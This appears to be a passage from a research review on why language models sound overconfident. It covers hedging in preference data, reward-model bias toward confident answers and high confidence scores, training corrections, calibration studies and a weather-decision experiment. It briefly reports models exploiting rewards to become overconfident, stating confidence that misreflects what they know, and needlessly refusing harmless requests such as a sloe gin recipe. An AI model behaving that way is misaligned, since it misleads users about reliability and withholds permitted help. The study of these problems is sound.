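The third premise is that raters' choices have a visible effect on preference data and reward models. Public datasets record hundreds of thousands of these choices. In most of the datasets, hedged answers lose more often than they win, although many of the losing hedged answers also fail to address the question. The datasets contain little evidence about numeric probabilities and none about the raters' numeracy.

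### Hedges in chosen and rejected texts

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined four datasets that OpenAssistant had used to train an openly available reward model. They searched for 105 expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", and 76 of certainty, such as "I'm confident", taken from the answers that nine models gave to multiple-choice questions in 2023. The table shows how often each kind appeared in the datasets.

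| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of uncertainty | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Expression of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |

In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Both differences are small but statistically significant. Raters also preferred plain texts to emphatic ones, choosing them 9% more often.

If the first figure means that hedged texts won 45.5% of their comparisons with plain texts, the Bradley-Terry formula gives plain texts a reward lead of about 0.18. That is less than half the lead in the mammogram example, but training with β = 0.1 would still turn even odds into about 6 to 1 in favour of the plain text. But the three margins do not fit a single scale. If plain texts beat emphatic ones by 9 points and emphatic ones beat hedged ones by 8, the formula predicts that plain texts should beat hedged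 ones by about 17 points, not 9. The comparisons involve different prompts, and hedges may suit some better than others, so the penalty for hedging probably varies a good deal.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the penalty to human bias, but people may not have made all the choices. Two of the four datasets come from OpenAI and contain human comparisons of summaries and of answers based on web searches. The third is Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The fourth is called "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", which suggests that its creators labelled one model's output as better without asking a person. The published figures pool all four datasets, so they do not show how large the penalty is in the human choices alone.

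The list of phrases is also a rough tool. Zhou and colleagues built it from answers to multiple-choice questions and warn that it may need to be adapted for other kinds of text. The second most common hedge in those answers was "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which is close to a refusal. Most of the common phrases express the speaker's own doubt, which sports fans also marked down, and few describe how likely an event is.

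### How people use a hedge

A rater who rejects a hedged answer might still have made good use of it. Zhou and colleagues tested how people act on hedges by asking 25 people in the United States to imagine an AI agent helping them with trivia about the capitals of little-known countries. Participants saw only the beginning of each reply, such as "I think it's…", and decided whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer later.

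They relied on Marvin 89% of the time when he sounded certain and 10% of the time when he hedged. When he gave a plain statement such as "The answer is…", they relied on him 86% of the time. People therefore treat a bare assertion as a claim of near-certainty, which means that a model trained to drop its hedges will sound more confident even if it never says "I'm certain". Individual phrases varied widely:

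| Opening of the reply | Share of participants who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "It is possible it's" | 20% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "It's very likely it's" | 56% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

With 25 participants, each person accounts for 4 percentage points, so the odd result that participants relied more on "likely" answers than on "very likely" ones reflects a difference of three people. The gap between "likely" and "probable" is harder to dismiss, and it fits surveys in which people disagree widely about what probability words mean.

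Other groups of 25 played 50 rounds in which they saw Marvin's whole answer, decided whether to rely on it, and then learned whether they had been right. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. When Marvin hedged only his wrong answers, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. The researchers then tested the effect of five misleading statements from Marvin in the first 20 rounds.

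| Marvin's early mistakes | Right decisions in miscalibrated rounds | Right decisions in calibrated rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sounding sure of wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Hedging correct answers | 66% | 98% |

People recovered fully from needless hedging but not from false confidence. They also began to rely slightly more on hedged answers, all of which were wrong. Raters who compare two answers to a single question get no such feedback, so they cannot learn that a hedge would have prevented a mistake.

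The study provides no evidence about percentages or numeracy. Zhou and colleagues left out phrases such as "Confidence: 90%" because such phrases would have stood out among the more natural ones. They also collected no demographic information.

### Preferences that a dataset can measure

Raters can express a preference only about something that differs between the answers. Movva and colleagues make this precise by treating a preference dataset as the product of three probabilities:

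P(prompt) × P(answers | prompt) × P(choice | answers, prompt)

Raters' numeracy affects the last of these directly. It may also affect the first when raters write their own prompts, as they did for HH-RLHF and PRISM, because more numerate people may ask more questions that call for a number. The middle term depends on the models that write the answers and on how developers use them.

The reward formula shows why differences matter. Suppose, as a simplification, that a reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as its length or whether it contains a percentage. The gap in reward between two answers is then

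r_A − r_B = Σ wₖ (fₖ(A) − fₖ(B))

where fₖ(A) is how strongly answer A shows feature k, and wₖ is the weight the reward model gives that feature. If both answers contain a percentage, or neither does, that feature's term is zero. The rater's choice then gives training no reason to change the weight.

Zhou and colleagues found a hedge in about 4.5% of chosen texts and 5% of rejected texts, so at most 9.5% of pairs had a hedge in only one text. More than 90% of the choices therefore could not show whether raters preferred hedging to not hedging. Pairs with only one hedged text may be even rarer with newer models, as *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models favour decisiveness and seldom hedge. If developers take both answers from a model like that, raters will rarely have a hedged answer to choose.

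Developers can change this by generating answers differently. PRISM and Community Alignment gave their raters the same task but generated the answers differently. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, and the answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the topic at all. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with "diverse values", and these differed mainly in content. To find out whether raters like ranges, a developer could similarly ask a model for one answer with a range and one without.

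### Finding the features that predict a choice

Zhou and colleagues decided in advance which phrases to look for. Movva and colleagues instead used a method that discovers the differences between answers from the data. It has four steps:

1. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using about four of them for each pair.
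3. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes what separates the answers. Another model applies that description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results match the feature.
4. A regression estimates how each feature affects the chance of winning.

The regression uses the same logistic function as the reward model:

P(A chosen) = σ(a + b·z + c·ℓ)

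Here z is how much more strongly A shows the feature than B does, and ℓ is the difference in their word counts. The coefficient b measures the preference for the feature, c adjusts for length, and a allows for any tendency to choose A regardless of the feature or length. The researchers use this model to calculate how many percentage points the feature adds to an answer's win rate.

Written explanations from some Community Alignment raters allowed a check on the method. A language model judged that 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the features active in that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The method finds only correlations, so raters who seem to dislike uncertainty may be reacting to something that tends to accompany it. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn the association either way, and might learn to avoid all uncertainty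 when raters only wanted a useful answer.

### Hedging, deflecting and refusing

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. The table lists the features most closely related to uncertainty, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers and hypotheticals | −21 |
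| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
| LMArena | Asks clarifying questions or gives context or caveats before answering | −4 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
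| PKU-SafeRLHF | Uses tentative language instead of assertive statements | +3 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a definitive answer or guidance instead of hedging or refusing | +9 |

Raters mostly penalised uncertainty when it replaced an answer. Tentative or conditional wording within an answer had a small effect, which was sometimes positive. The contrast is clearest in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where definitive answers gained 9 points over those that hedged or refused, while tentative language by itself gained 3. The 3-point gain may be chance, since only 7 of the dataset's 16 features reliably predicted choices. In PRISM, raters disliked both definitive opinions and uncertain non-answers, which suggests that they wanted a balanced answer with some substance.

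In one of the Community Alignment explanations, a rater favoured a conditional answer about the language level needed for a job. The answer gave one level for most positions and a higher one for senior or research roles, and the rater complained that an alternative was "too strict". Expressing uncertainty this way tells the reader what the answer depends on.

LMArena is the main exception, where cautious framing lost 21 points. Its users also disliked outright refusals more than almost anything else (−31 points). Some of the cautious answers may effectively have been refusals, since disclaimers and hypotheticals are common ways of avoiding a request.

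The HH-RLHF result is limited evidence about how raters judge stated probabilities, although it is often the most tempting to cite because Anthropic recruited those raters to train a model. When Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different embedding model, a closely related feature was described as deflecting the question "by expressing confusion or lack of knowledge". That description fits a confused chatbot better than one that gives a 7% chance of cancer. The method also explains HH-RLHF less well than any other dataset. Its features captured only 30% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, compared with 93% for LMArena.

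The Reddit figures come from users voting on other users' comments, not from paid raters. Movva and colleagues counted a comment as preferred if it had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the comment it was compared with. Reddit users also liked anecdotes and jokes, which paid raters tended to dislike in HH-RLHF and PRISM, so paid raters may not share their preference for definitive answers either.

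A more basic limit is that the data behind every row of the table exclude questions with objectively correct answers. Movva and colleagues removed these because correctness might otherwise dominate the choice between answers, and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. They kept ambiguous cases, but probably removed many questions about measurable risks, such as the chance of cancer after a callback. The remaining questions are mostly about advice and opinion, where being unsure has less to do with calibration.

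### The missing numbers

The appendix to Movva and colleagues' paper lists 160 features across the seven datasets, and none is about percentages, probabilities, statistics or ranges. The nearest is from Reddit, where comments that omitted "measurements, exact data, and external links" won 7 percentage points more often. Because the feature combines all three, readers may have objected to the links rather than the figures. "Exact data" could also refer to the dimensions of a shelf or the risk of a disease.

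The absence of numeric features does not show that raters are indifferent to numbers. With only 32 features per dataset, the autoencoder has to concentrate on common differences between answers, and pairs in which only one answer gives a probability are probably rare. Movva and colleagues also tried 128 features. In Community Alignment, this raised the number of distinct features they could interpret from 24 to 72, but also produced more duplicates. A search for numeric features could start with this larger set.

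A more direct approach would specify the feature in advance. To compare preferences across datasets, Movva and colleagues had a language model read 10,000 random pairs from each and mark which answer showed a given feature more strongly. A researcher could use the same method to mark which answer states a probability as a number. If this differed in 1% of pairs, the sample would contain about 100 useful comparisons, and the estimated win rate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That would be enough to detect a strong preference but not a modest one. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,100 such pairs, or 110,000 pairs in all, so it would be more efficient to generate pairs of answers that differ in this feature.

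### Confident answers and missed errors

Confidence can also lead raters to prefer an answer by making it seem more accurate. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some answers, a hidden instruction told the model to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Online workers then marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked 300 of those themselves. The table gives the share of answers with factual errors, excluding refusals.

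| Tone | Errors according to workers | Errors according to researchers | Workers' figure as a share of researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The workers reported the most errors in cautious answers and the fewest in assertive ones, while the researchers found the opposite. The cautious answers were more accurate partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so either they did not check or an assertive tone convinced them they did not need to.

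The researchers' figures are less certain than they look because each percentage is based on about 60 answers, from a total of 300 spread over five kinds of instruction. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. The researchers also rated the answers themselves, knowing what they were testing, and acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The contrast between cautious and assertive answers is large enough to take seriously, but the exact gaps could easily change in a larger study.

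Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how highly workers rated its quality. Separate groups gave the two ratings, so the correlation is not simply due to the same person liking an answer and scoring it highly on everything. It probably still overstates how much raters value confidence, because workers answered the question "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and a good answer is likely to be persuasive whatever its tone.

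The cautious instruction also made the answers worse in other ways. It raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it did not know much about that but could explain ordinary gin, and suggested asking a friend. Another declined on the grounds that answering might encourage something dangerous. Raters who marked these answers down were judging a missing recipe as well as a hedge. Hosking and colleagues say they cannot tell whether assertiveness raises perceived quality or good answers seem more assertive.

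An earlier experiment in the same paper helps explain why refusals do so badly in preference data. One group of workers marked ten types of error in 900 texts, and another rated the texts' overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Training on such ratings would penalize a model more for declining to answer than for answering wrongly. The workers also tended to see factual errors in answers that the researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong question, even though they were told to judge factual accuracy separately. A bad overall impression evidently affected their judgment of accuracy.

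If a precise figure sounds as authoritative as an assertive tone, raters may overlook errors in it too. More numerate raters might be better at spotting implausible percentages. The experiment cannot settle either point, because none of the instructions asked for probabilities or ranges and the researchers did not test the workers' numeracy.

### Differences between raters

An average preference can hide people who disagree with it. Community Alignment records which rater made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could let the coefficient b vary from person to person. Raters differed most over prose and bulleted lists. Most strongly preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred prose. They disagreed less about answers that depend on the person's circumstances. This feature was not among the five that divided raters most or the five that divided them least, so its standard deviation of b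 is between 0.08 and 0.21. When such an answer differed from the alternative by a typical amount, a rater one standard deviation more favourable than average would choose it only about 52% to 55% of the time.

The researchers also tested whether preferences differed between groups of raters, using

P(A chosen) = σ(a + (b + d_g)·z + c·ℓ)

where d_g is the extra preference of group g. Raters with different levels of education differed significantly on four features, including lists and practical suggestions. Conditional answers were not among them, and they did not divide raters by age, country, gender or politics either. This is mild evidence against the idea that less numerate raters reject uncertain answers. It is only mild because education is a poor substitute for numeracy in an educated pool, and because "it depends on your budget" makes few demands on anyone's grasp of probability.

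This would become the missing test if a numeracy score replaced education and enough pairs differed in how they used numbers. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people oversee AI systems, comes closest to collecting the right measurements. Its participants answered four main questions, too few to reveal one person's preferences, and then took the Berlin and Schwartz numeracy tests and a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test.

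A group of raters could influence a reward model with relatively few labels. Movva and colleagues showed this with LMArena comparisons in which voters had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe answer 8.9% of the time on a standard test, where guessing would score 25%. After the researchers reversed 1,000 of the votes and retrained the model, it scored 46.2%, with no measurable loss in other skills. They had chosen the votes that showed the preference most strongly, so 1,000 ordinary labels would have had less effect. Researchers could test the third premise the same way, by removing less numerate raters' choices instead of reversing them.

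## How reward models and trained models treat stated confidence

Raters chose hedged answers only slightly less often than plain ones, but reward models can penalise hedges heavily. Zhou and colleagues measured this penalty in the OpenAssistant reward model, which was trained on the four datasets they had searched for hedges. They paired questions about capital cities with openings such as "I think it's" and recorded the reward for 183 pairs.

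| Opening of the reply | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 |
| Expression of certainty | 0.82 |
| Hedge | −1.86 |

The order of the reward scores matches the human choices, but the gaps between scores are far wider than those choices imply. Plain openings score 5.89 points higher than hedged ones. With that gap, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters would choose the plain opening 99.7% of the time. In the preference data, plain texts won about 54.5% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.18 points.

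The test probably exaggerates the difference. "I think it's" is not an answer, so the reward model could score only its tone. Hedged replies in preference data often fail to answer the question, so the model may have learned to associate an opening hedge with a non-answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) retested the same reward model with complete answers. Given a direct and a hedged version of the same wrong answer, the model preferred the direct one in 61% to 73% of cases, depending on the set of questions. A steady gap of nearly six points would have produced a figure close to 100%. The reward model also performs poorly in general, scoring 26% on RewardBench 2, a standard test on which guessing scores about 25%.

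Zhou and colleagues also looked for the bias in text written by three OpenAI models from successive stages of training. The original model and the one that had learned from example answers both used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the one that had gone through RLHF did the opposite. The fourth premise, that training turns a bias in the reward model into behaviour, predicts this reversal, though the three models may have differed in other ways too. Across nine models in 2023, 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

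### Confidence scores added to answers

Numeracy matters most when confidence is stated as a number rather than in words. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether numeric confidence also affects reward models' ratings. They took pairs of answers from the original RewardBench, in which one answer is better than the other, and appended a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each. An instruction before the question explained that the scale ran from 0 to 10. They drew high scores at random from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3, so a score carried no information about the answer.

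When two copies of an answer differed only in their confidence score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score, for both the better and the worse answers. When the better answer had a low score and the worse answer a high one, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than they had without scores. Every reward model in the study showed this bias to some degree. It was weaker, but still present, when the researchers left out the instruction about the scale.

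Leng and colleagues also asked language models to rate their confidence before and after RLHF. The models' scores ranged widely before RLHF, but afterwards most were near the top of the scale.

### Two changes to training

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections, named after proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that many developers use in the last step of RLHF.

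PPO-M changes the reward model. The researchers made four versions of each pair of answers, giving both the chosen and the rejected answer a high score and a low one. They then trained the reward model further to minimise

−log σ(r_chosen,high − r_chosen,low) − log σ(r_rejected,low − r_rejected,high)

The first term rewards high confidence in answers raters chose, and the second rewards low confidence in answers they rejected. The method relies on the raters' choices instead of a record of which answers are true, so it is only as good as those choices. If most raters wrongly thought that a positive test meant an 80% chance of disease, PPO-M would train the reward model to favour high confidence in that answer.

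PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, r̄ is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer earns one point more than average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points and stating 20% subtracts 0.6. If it earns one point less, stating 90% subtracts 0.8.

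Because the adjustment is linear in s, stating 100% gives a model the most reward whenever its expected reward is above average, however slightly, and stating 0% does so whenever its expected reward is below average. A proper scoring rule does not push a model to these extremes, because it gives the best expected score for reporting one's true belief.

The researchers tested both methods on six sets of questions, ranging from school mathematics to professional exams. The table shows the average results for Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, when it answered without writing out its reasoning. "Discrimination" is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

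| Training | Calibration error (points) | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 43 | 0.55 | 51% |
| Ordinary PPO | 41 | 0.55 | 54% |
| PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 46 | 0.51 | 54% |
| PPO-M | 37 | 0.56 | 54% |
| PPO-C | 33 | 0.54 | 54% |

Ordinary PPO lowered this model's calibration error on four of the six sets, although Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse. For their other model, Mistral 7B, it raised the error on five of six, by less than two points each time. The third row is better evidence that a biased reward model can make a language model overconfident. There, a quarter of the single-question prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias toward high scores could affect training directly. Calibration error rose, and discrimination fell almost to the level of guessing. PPO-M used the same prompts with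 a corrected reward model, and its error was nine points lower.

Neither correction made the model much better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Most of the improvement came from the model stating lower confidence overall, which helps when a model is usually too confident but does not help a user decide which answers to doubt. With either correction, scores on two tests of general helpfulness stayed close to those for ordinary PPO.

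### Removing one direction

Fein and colleagues tested whether the bias against hedges persists in newer reward models. They examined the OpenAssistant model and four others that score near the top of RewardBench 2. They used multiple-choice questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and phrased the answers either directly ("The answer is…") or with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…").

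A capable reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. The models often ranked a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On school mathematics, the strongest of the five models ranked the hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

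The researchers then reduced the bias without retraining. Before a reward model gives an answer its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h, which you can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged these points for hedged answers and for direct ones, and took the line from one average to the other as the direction of hedging. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced h with

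h′ = h − (p·h)p

This removes the part of the point that lies along p and keeps the rest. In two dimensions, if p were the horizontal axis, the point (3, 4) would become (0, 4).

The method works because the last step of a reward model is usually a weighted sum, r = w·h. If a hedge moves h a distance d along p and changes nothing else, it changes the reward by d(w·p). The correction gives both versions of the answer the same position along p, so the difference in reward disappears. The table shows how much accuracy fell when the correct answer contained a hedge, averaged over four sets of questions.

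| Reward model | Score on RewardBench 2 | Fall in accuracy, original (points) | Fall in accuracy, corrected (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 26% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 70% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 80% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89% | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The four stronger models lost more accuracy than the old model, so better general judgment did not protect them from the bias. The correction almost eliminated the penalty and left the average RewardBench 2 score at 70.1%.

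The correction also showed that Skywork-Llama-8B contained some information about its own uncertainty, which the bias against hedges had hidden. On a general-knowledge test, the reward model had preferred the direct version of a correct answer almost every time, whether or not it could identify that answer as correct. After the correction, it preferred the direct version 65% of the time on questions it could answer and 34% of the time on those it could not. Fein and colleagues did not use this correction to train a language model, so its effect on what models write is unknown.

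In a second experiment, the answers ended with "low", "medium" or "high" confidence. The researchers measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it had picked the right answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the directions for the three labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, removing them lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, but removing only half of each component left it at 0.35. In that model, the directions apparently held useful information as well as bias.

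### Where the liking for high scores could come from

Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally contain no stated confidence scores, so reward models can hardly have learned directly from raters to prefer a confidence score of 9 over a 2.

Reward models may prefer high confidence scores because they learned to penalise hedges. "Confidence: 2" means much the same as "I'm not sure", which raters tend to reject. If a reward model represents the two in similar ways, a penalty for one will carry over to the other. A researcher could test this by removing the direction that represents hedging from the model's activations and checking whether the preference for high scores shrinks too.

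Reward models may also have treated a confidence score such as 9 out of 10 as a favourable rating of the answer, because the instruction asked for confidence in its "accuracy or helpfulness". This would help explain why the bias weakened without the instruction. Fein and colleagues used words instead of a numeric scale because they found that some reward models favoured particular numbers.

Some of the preference could predate human ratings, because a reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model already trained on large amounts of text and on example answers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* counted percentages in several kinds of text and found that 100% was exceedingly common in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people expressing complete certainty. In three of four datasets of example answers, expressions of certainty outnumbered hedges. Phrases common in the texts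 also tended to be common in commercial models' answers (rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53), though the correlation was weaker for confidence numbers. The paper could not confirm that those models had trained on those texts.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found an internal direction that raises or lowers a model's stated confidence. A direction taken from a model before instruction training still worked after that training, so part of the mechanism must exist before RLHF. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of models' inflated confidence to a small set of internal components, and adjusting only ten of them greatly improved calibration. That study used models already trained to follow instructions and does not show whether RLHF strengthens these components.

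Some of the preference for confident answers may come from other AI models, since an AI judge that favours such answers would pass on that preference without any human rater. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study that identified synthetic data, along with instruction training, as a main cause of miscalibration. Fein and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models, which suggests that reward models learn from the style of model-written data as well as its quality.

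Optimising a reward could make a model overconfident, whatever the reward is based on. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes an account by Xie and colleagues in which models that learn to imitate example answers tend towards calibrated confidence, while models that pursue a reward become overconfident by exploiting it. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, argues that benchmarks add to the problem when they do not penalise wrong answers. If a correct answer gains a point and a wrong one loses a point, a guess with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when p is above 50%.

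These explanations weaken the case for rater numeracy as a cause of overconfidence, because none requires a rater to misread a number. Anyone can understand "I'm not sure", so statisticians could dislike hedges as much as other raters do, and a reward model trained on their choices could still favor high confidence scores. Replacing the less numerate raters also wouldn't change the earlier training text or the AI judges. Numeracy would be a more plausible cause if reward models trained on more numerate raters' choices favored high confidence scores less, but no published experiment appears to have tested this.

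A confidence score also differs from the probability of an event. "Confidence: 9" describes how sure the speaker is, while "a 7% chance that it is cancer" describes the patient's risk, and a speaker can be very sure that the risk is 7%. Neither Leng and colleagues nor Fein and colleagues tested answers that state the probability of an event. Researchers could do so without recruiting raters, by giving open reward models the six mammogram answers along with "a 93% chance that it is not cancer". If the models scored the 93% answer higher than the 7% answer, they would be responding to the size of the number or to the reassuring wording, since both answers state the same risk.

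### Stated confidence in recent models

In models from 2025 and 2026, stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested what stated confidence predicts. Models answered a question and rated their confidence. Later they saw their answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to reply "I don't know". For four models that answered without a long chain of reasoning, the numeric ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the models' internal probabilities for their answers. The ratings predicted whether a model would give its answer better than they predicted whether the answer was right, typically by about 0.20 on the same scale. Four reasoning models showed the same general pattern.

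On one test, Google's Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time, so the number carried almost no information. Models often contain better information about their accuracy than they express. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* found well-calibrated information about accuracy inside models, but it lies along a direction almost at right angles to the one that governs stated confidence, so changing one barely affects the other.

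Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared models with and without reasoning training and found that this training alone did not bring the models' wording closer to their internal confidence. They also had another model rate how decisive each step of a model's written reasoning sounded, from 0 to 1. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, answered 87% of olympiad mathematics problems correctly and had an average decisiveness of 0.75. On a set of very hard expert questions, its accuracy fell to 11%, but its decisiveness fell only to 0.55.

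Reasoning models start with a narrow set of habitual confidence values. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), this hampers later training because a model seldom produces other values and so cannot learn that they would earn more reward. The paper's remedy is to have a model attempt each question several times, calculate confidence targets from the results, and train on those targets before reinforcement learning begins. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

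*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* found that the stated confidence of leading models was even less informative. For five of the six models tested, confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed widely and consistently between models, so a rating revealed more about which model had answered than about the answer. The models were guessing authors' ages from their writing, and they may judge their own accuracy better on more ordinary questions.

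Context also affects whether models use numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* tested six commercial models on 250 trivia questions, sometimes asking them to play a role. In a neutral setting, most models either expressed no uncertainty or used only words or only numbers. When they played a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, and often used both. Raters' preference for words or numbers is therefore at most one of several influences on which form a model uses.

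Models can also show overconfidence by answering when they should decline. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses instead of declining on questions it cannot answer correctly. On this test in 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed on 88% of such questions, compared with 48% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Differences in what the two companies reward during training could explain the gap, and nothing in the test ties it to raters' numeracy. The test also does not measure stated probabilities, so a model that rarely guesses could still put a woman's chance of cancer after a mammogram callback at 40% instead of 7%.

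## When a preference against numbers is a mistake

Anyone who corrects for raters' low numeracy assumes that a rater who rejects a numeric answer has made a mistake. Whether it is a mistake depends on what makes an answer good. A rater's choice shows which answer the rater likes, but readers may understand a different answer better, and a third may lead them to better decisions.

### Liking, understanding and deciding

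Imagine that the manager of a road maintenance company asks a model about tonight's weather. Salting the roads costs $1,000. If she doesn't salt them and they freeze, she pays a $6,000 penalty. The chance of freezing is 20%.

| Answer | What it does best | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "It will probably stay above freezing." | Pleases a reader who dislikes percentages | It is short and reassuring |
| "There is a 20% chance of freezing." | Informs | She can state the risk correctly |
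| "Salt the roads tonight." | Leads to the better decision | Salting costs less on average |

Leaving the roads unsalted costs 0.20 × $6,000 = $1,200 on average, more than the $1,000 cost of salting, so she should salt them. Salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing is above 1,000 ÷ 6,000, or about 17%. "It will probably stay above freezing" is true but encourages the wrong decision. The 20% figure helps only if she thinks to compare it with 17%. Telling her to salt the roads leads to the right decision, but she learns nothing about the risk and could not adapt if her costs changed.

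To find out what readers understood or decided, researchers have to test them after they have read the answer.

### The road-salting experiments

The manager's costs come from *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016), a doctoral thesis with three experiments on how people use forecasts. Participants decided whether to salt the roads on each of 60 simulated nights. Everyone saw a forecast of the lowest temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, others saw advice to salt whenever that chance was at least 17%, and in the last two experiments some saw both.

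The analysis covered 249 online workers in the first experiment, 339 students in the second and 695 online workers in the third. All took a version of the Berlin Numeracy Test. To remove the effect of luck, Grounds scored each decision by its expected cost, which was $1,000 for salting and, for not salting, $6,000 times the chance of freezing. The table shows the two experiments in which participants could earn a bonus for good decisions.

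| Forecast | Students' cost per night | Online workers' cost per night | Online workers' trust (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $1,100 | $1,053 | 2.66 |
| Temperature and advice | $1,096 | $1,032 | 2.77 |
| Temperature and probability | $1,051 | $1,020 | 3.02 |
| All three | $1,021 | $1,012 | 3.08 |

The probability improved decisions in both experiments, while advice alone did not reliably do so. Grounds suggests that people follow advice more readily when a probability gives them reason to trust it. Still, every group's average cost was higher than the $1,000 a night it would have cost to salt every night without reading the forecast. Following the 17% rule would have cost about $930. Advice reduced the most common error, which was taking a small risk too lightly. On nights with a 17% to 23% chance of freezing, the online workers in the third experiment left the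 roads unsalted 60% of the time.

More numerate people generally made better decisions even when they saw only the temperature, so numeracy helps with more than reading percentages. It may also help people weigh the cost of salt against the penalty. Leaving the percentage out of a forecast would not have removed the less numerate participants' disadvantage. In the third experiment, numeracy by itself explained 3% to 11% of the variation in costs, depending on the forecast.

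Grounds also checked whether probabilities harmed people who scored 2 or less out of 7 on the numeracy test, about a third of all participants. Their decisions did not differ significantly between forecasts in any experiment, so Grounds concludes that probabilities neither hurt nor clearly helped them. That may understate the benefit. In the third experiment, adding a probability cut these participants' average cost from $1,070 to $1,035 a night. That $35 saving was close to the $32 for participants as a whole, but with fewer people it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

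Trust in the forecasts followed a different pattern from good decisions. Numeracy did not predict trust in any of the experiments. In the first experiment, which paid everyone the same, people trusted forecasts more when they included a probability, but their decisions did not improve significantly. Raters who earn the same whichever answer they choose are in a similar position, so their approval of a number does not show that they would use it well.

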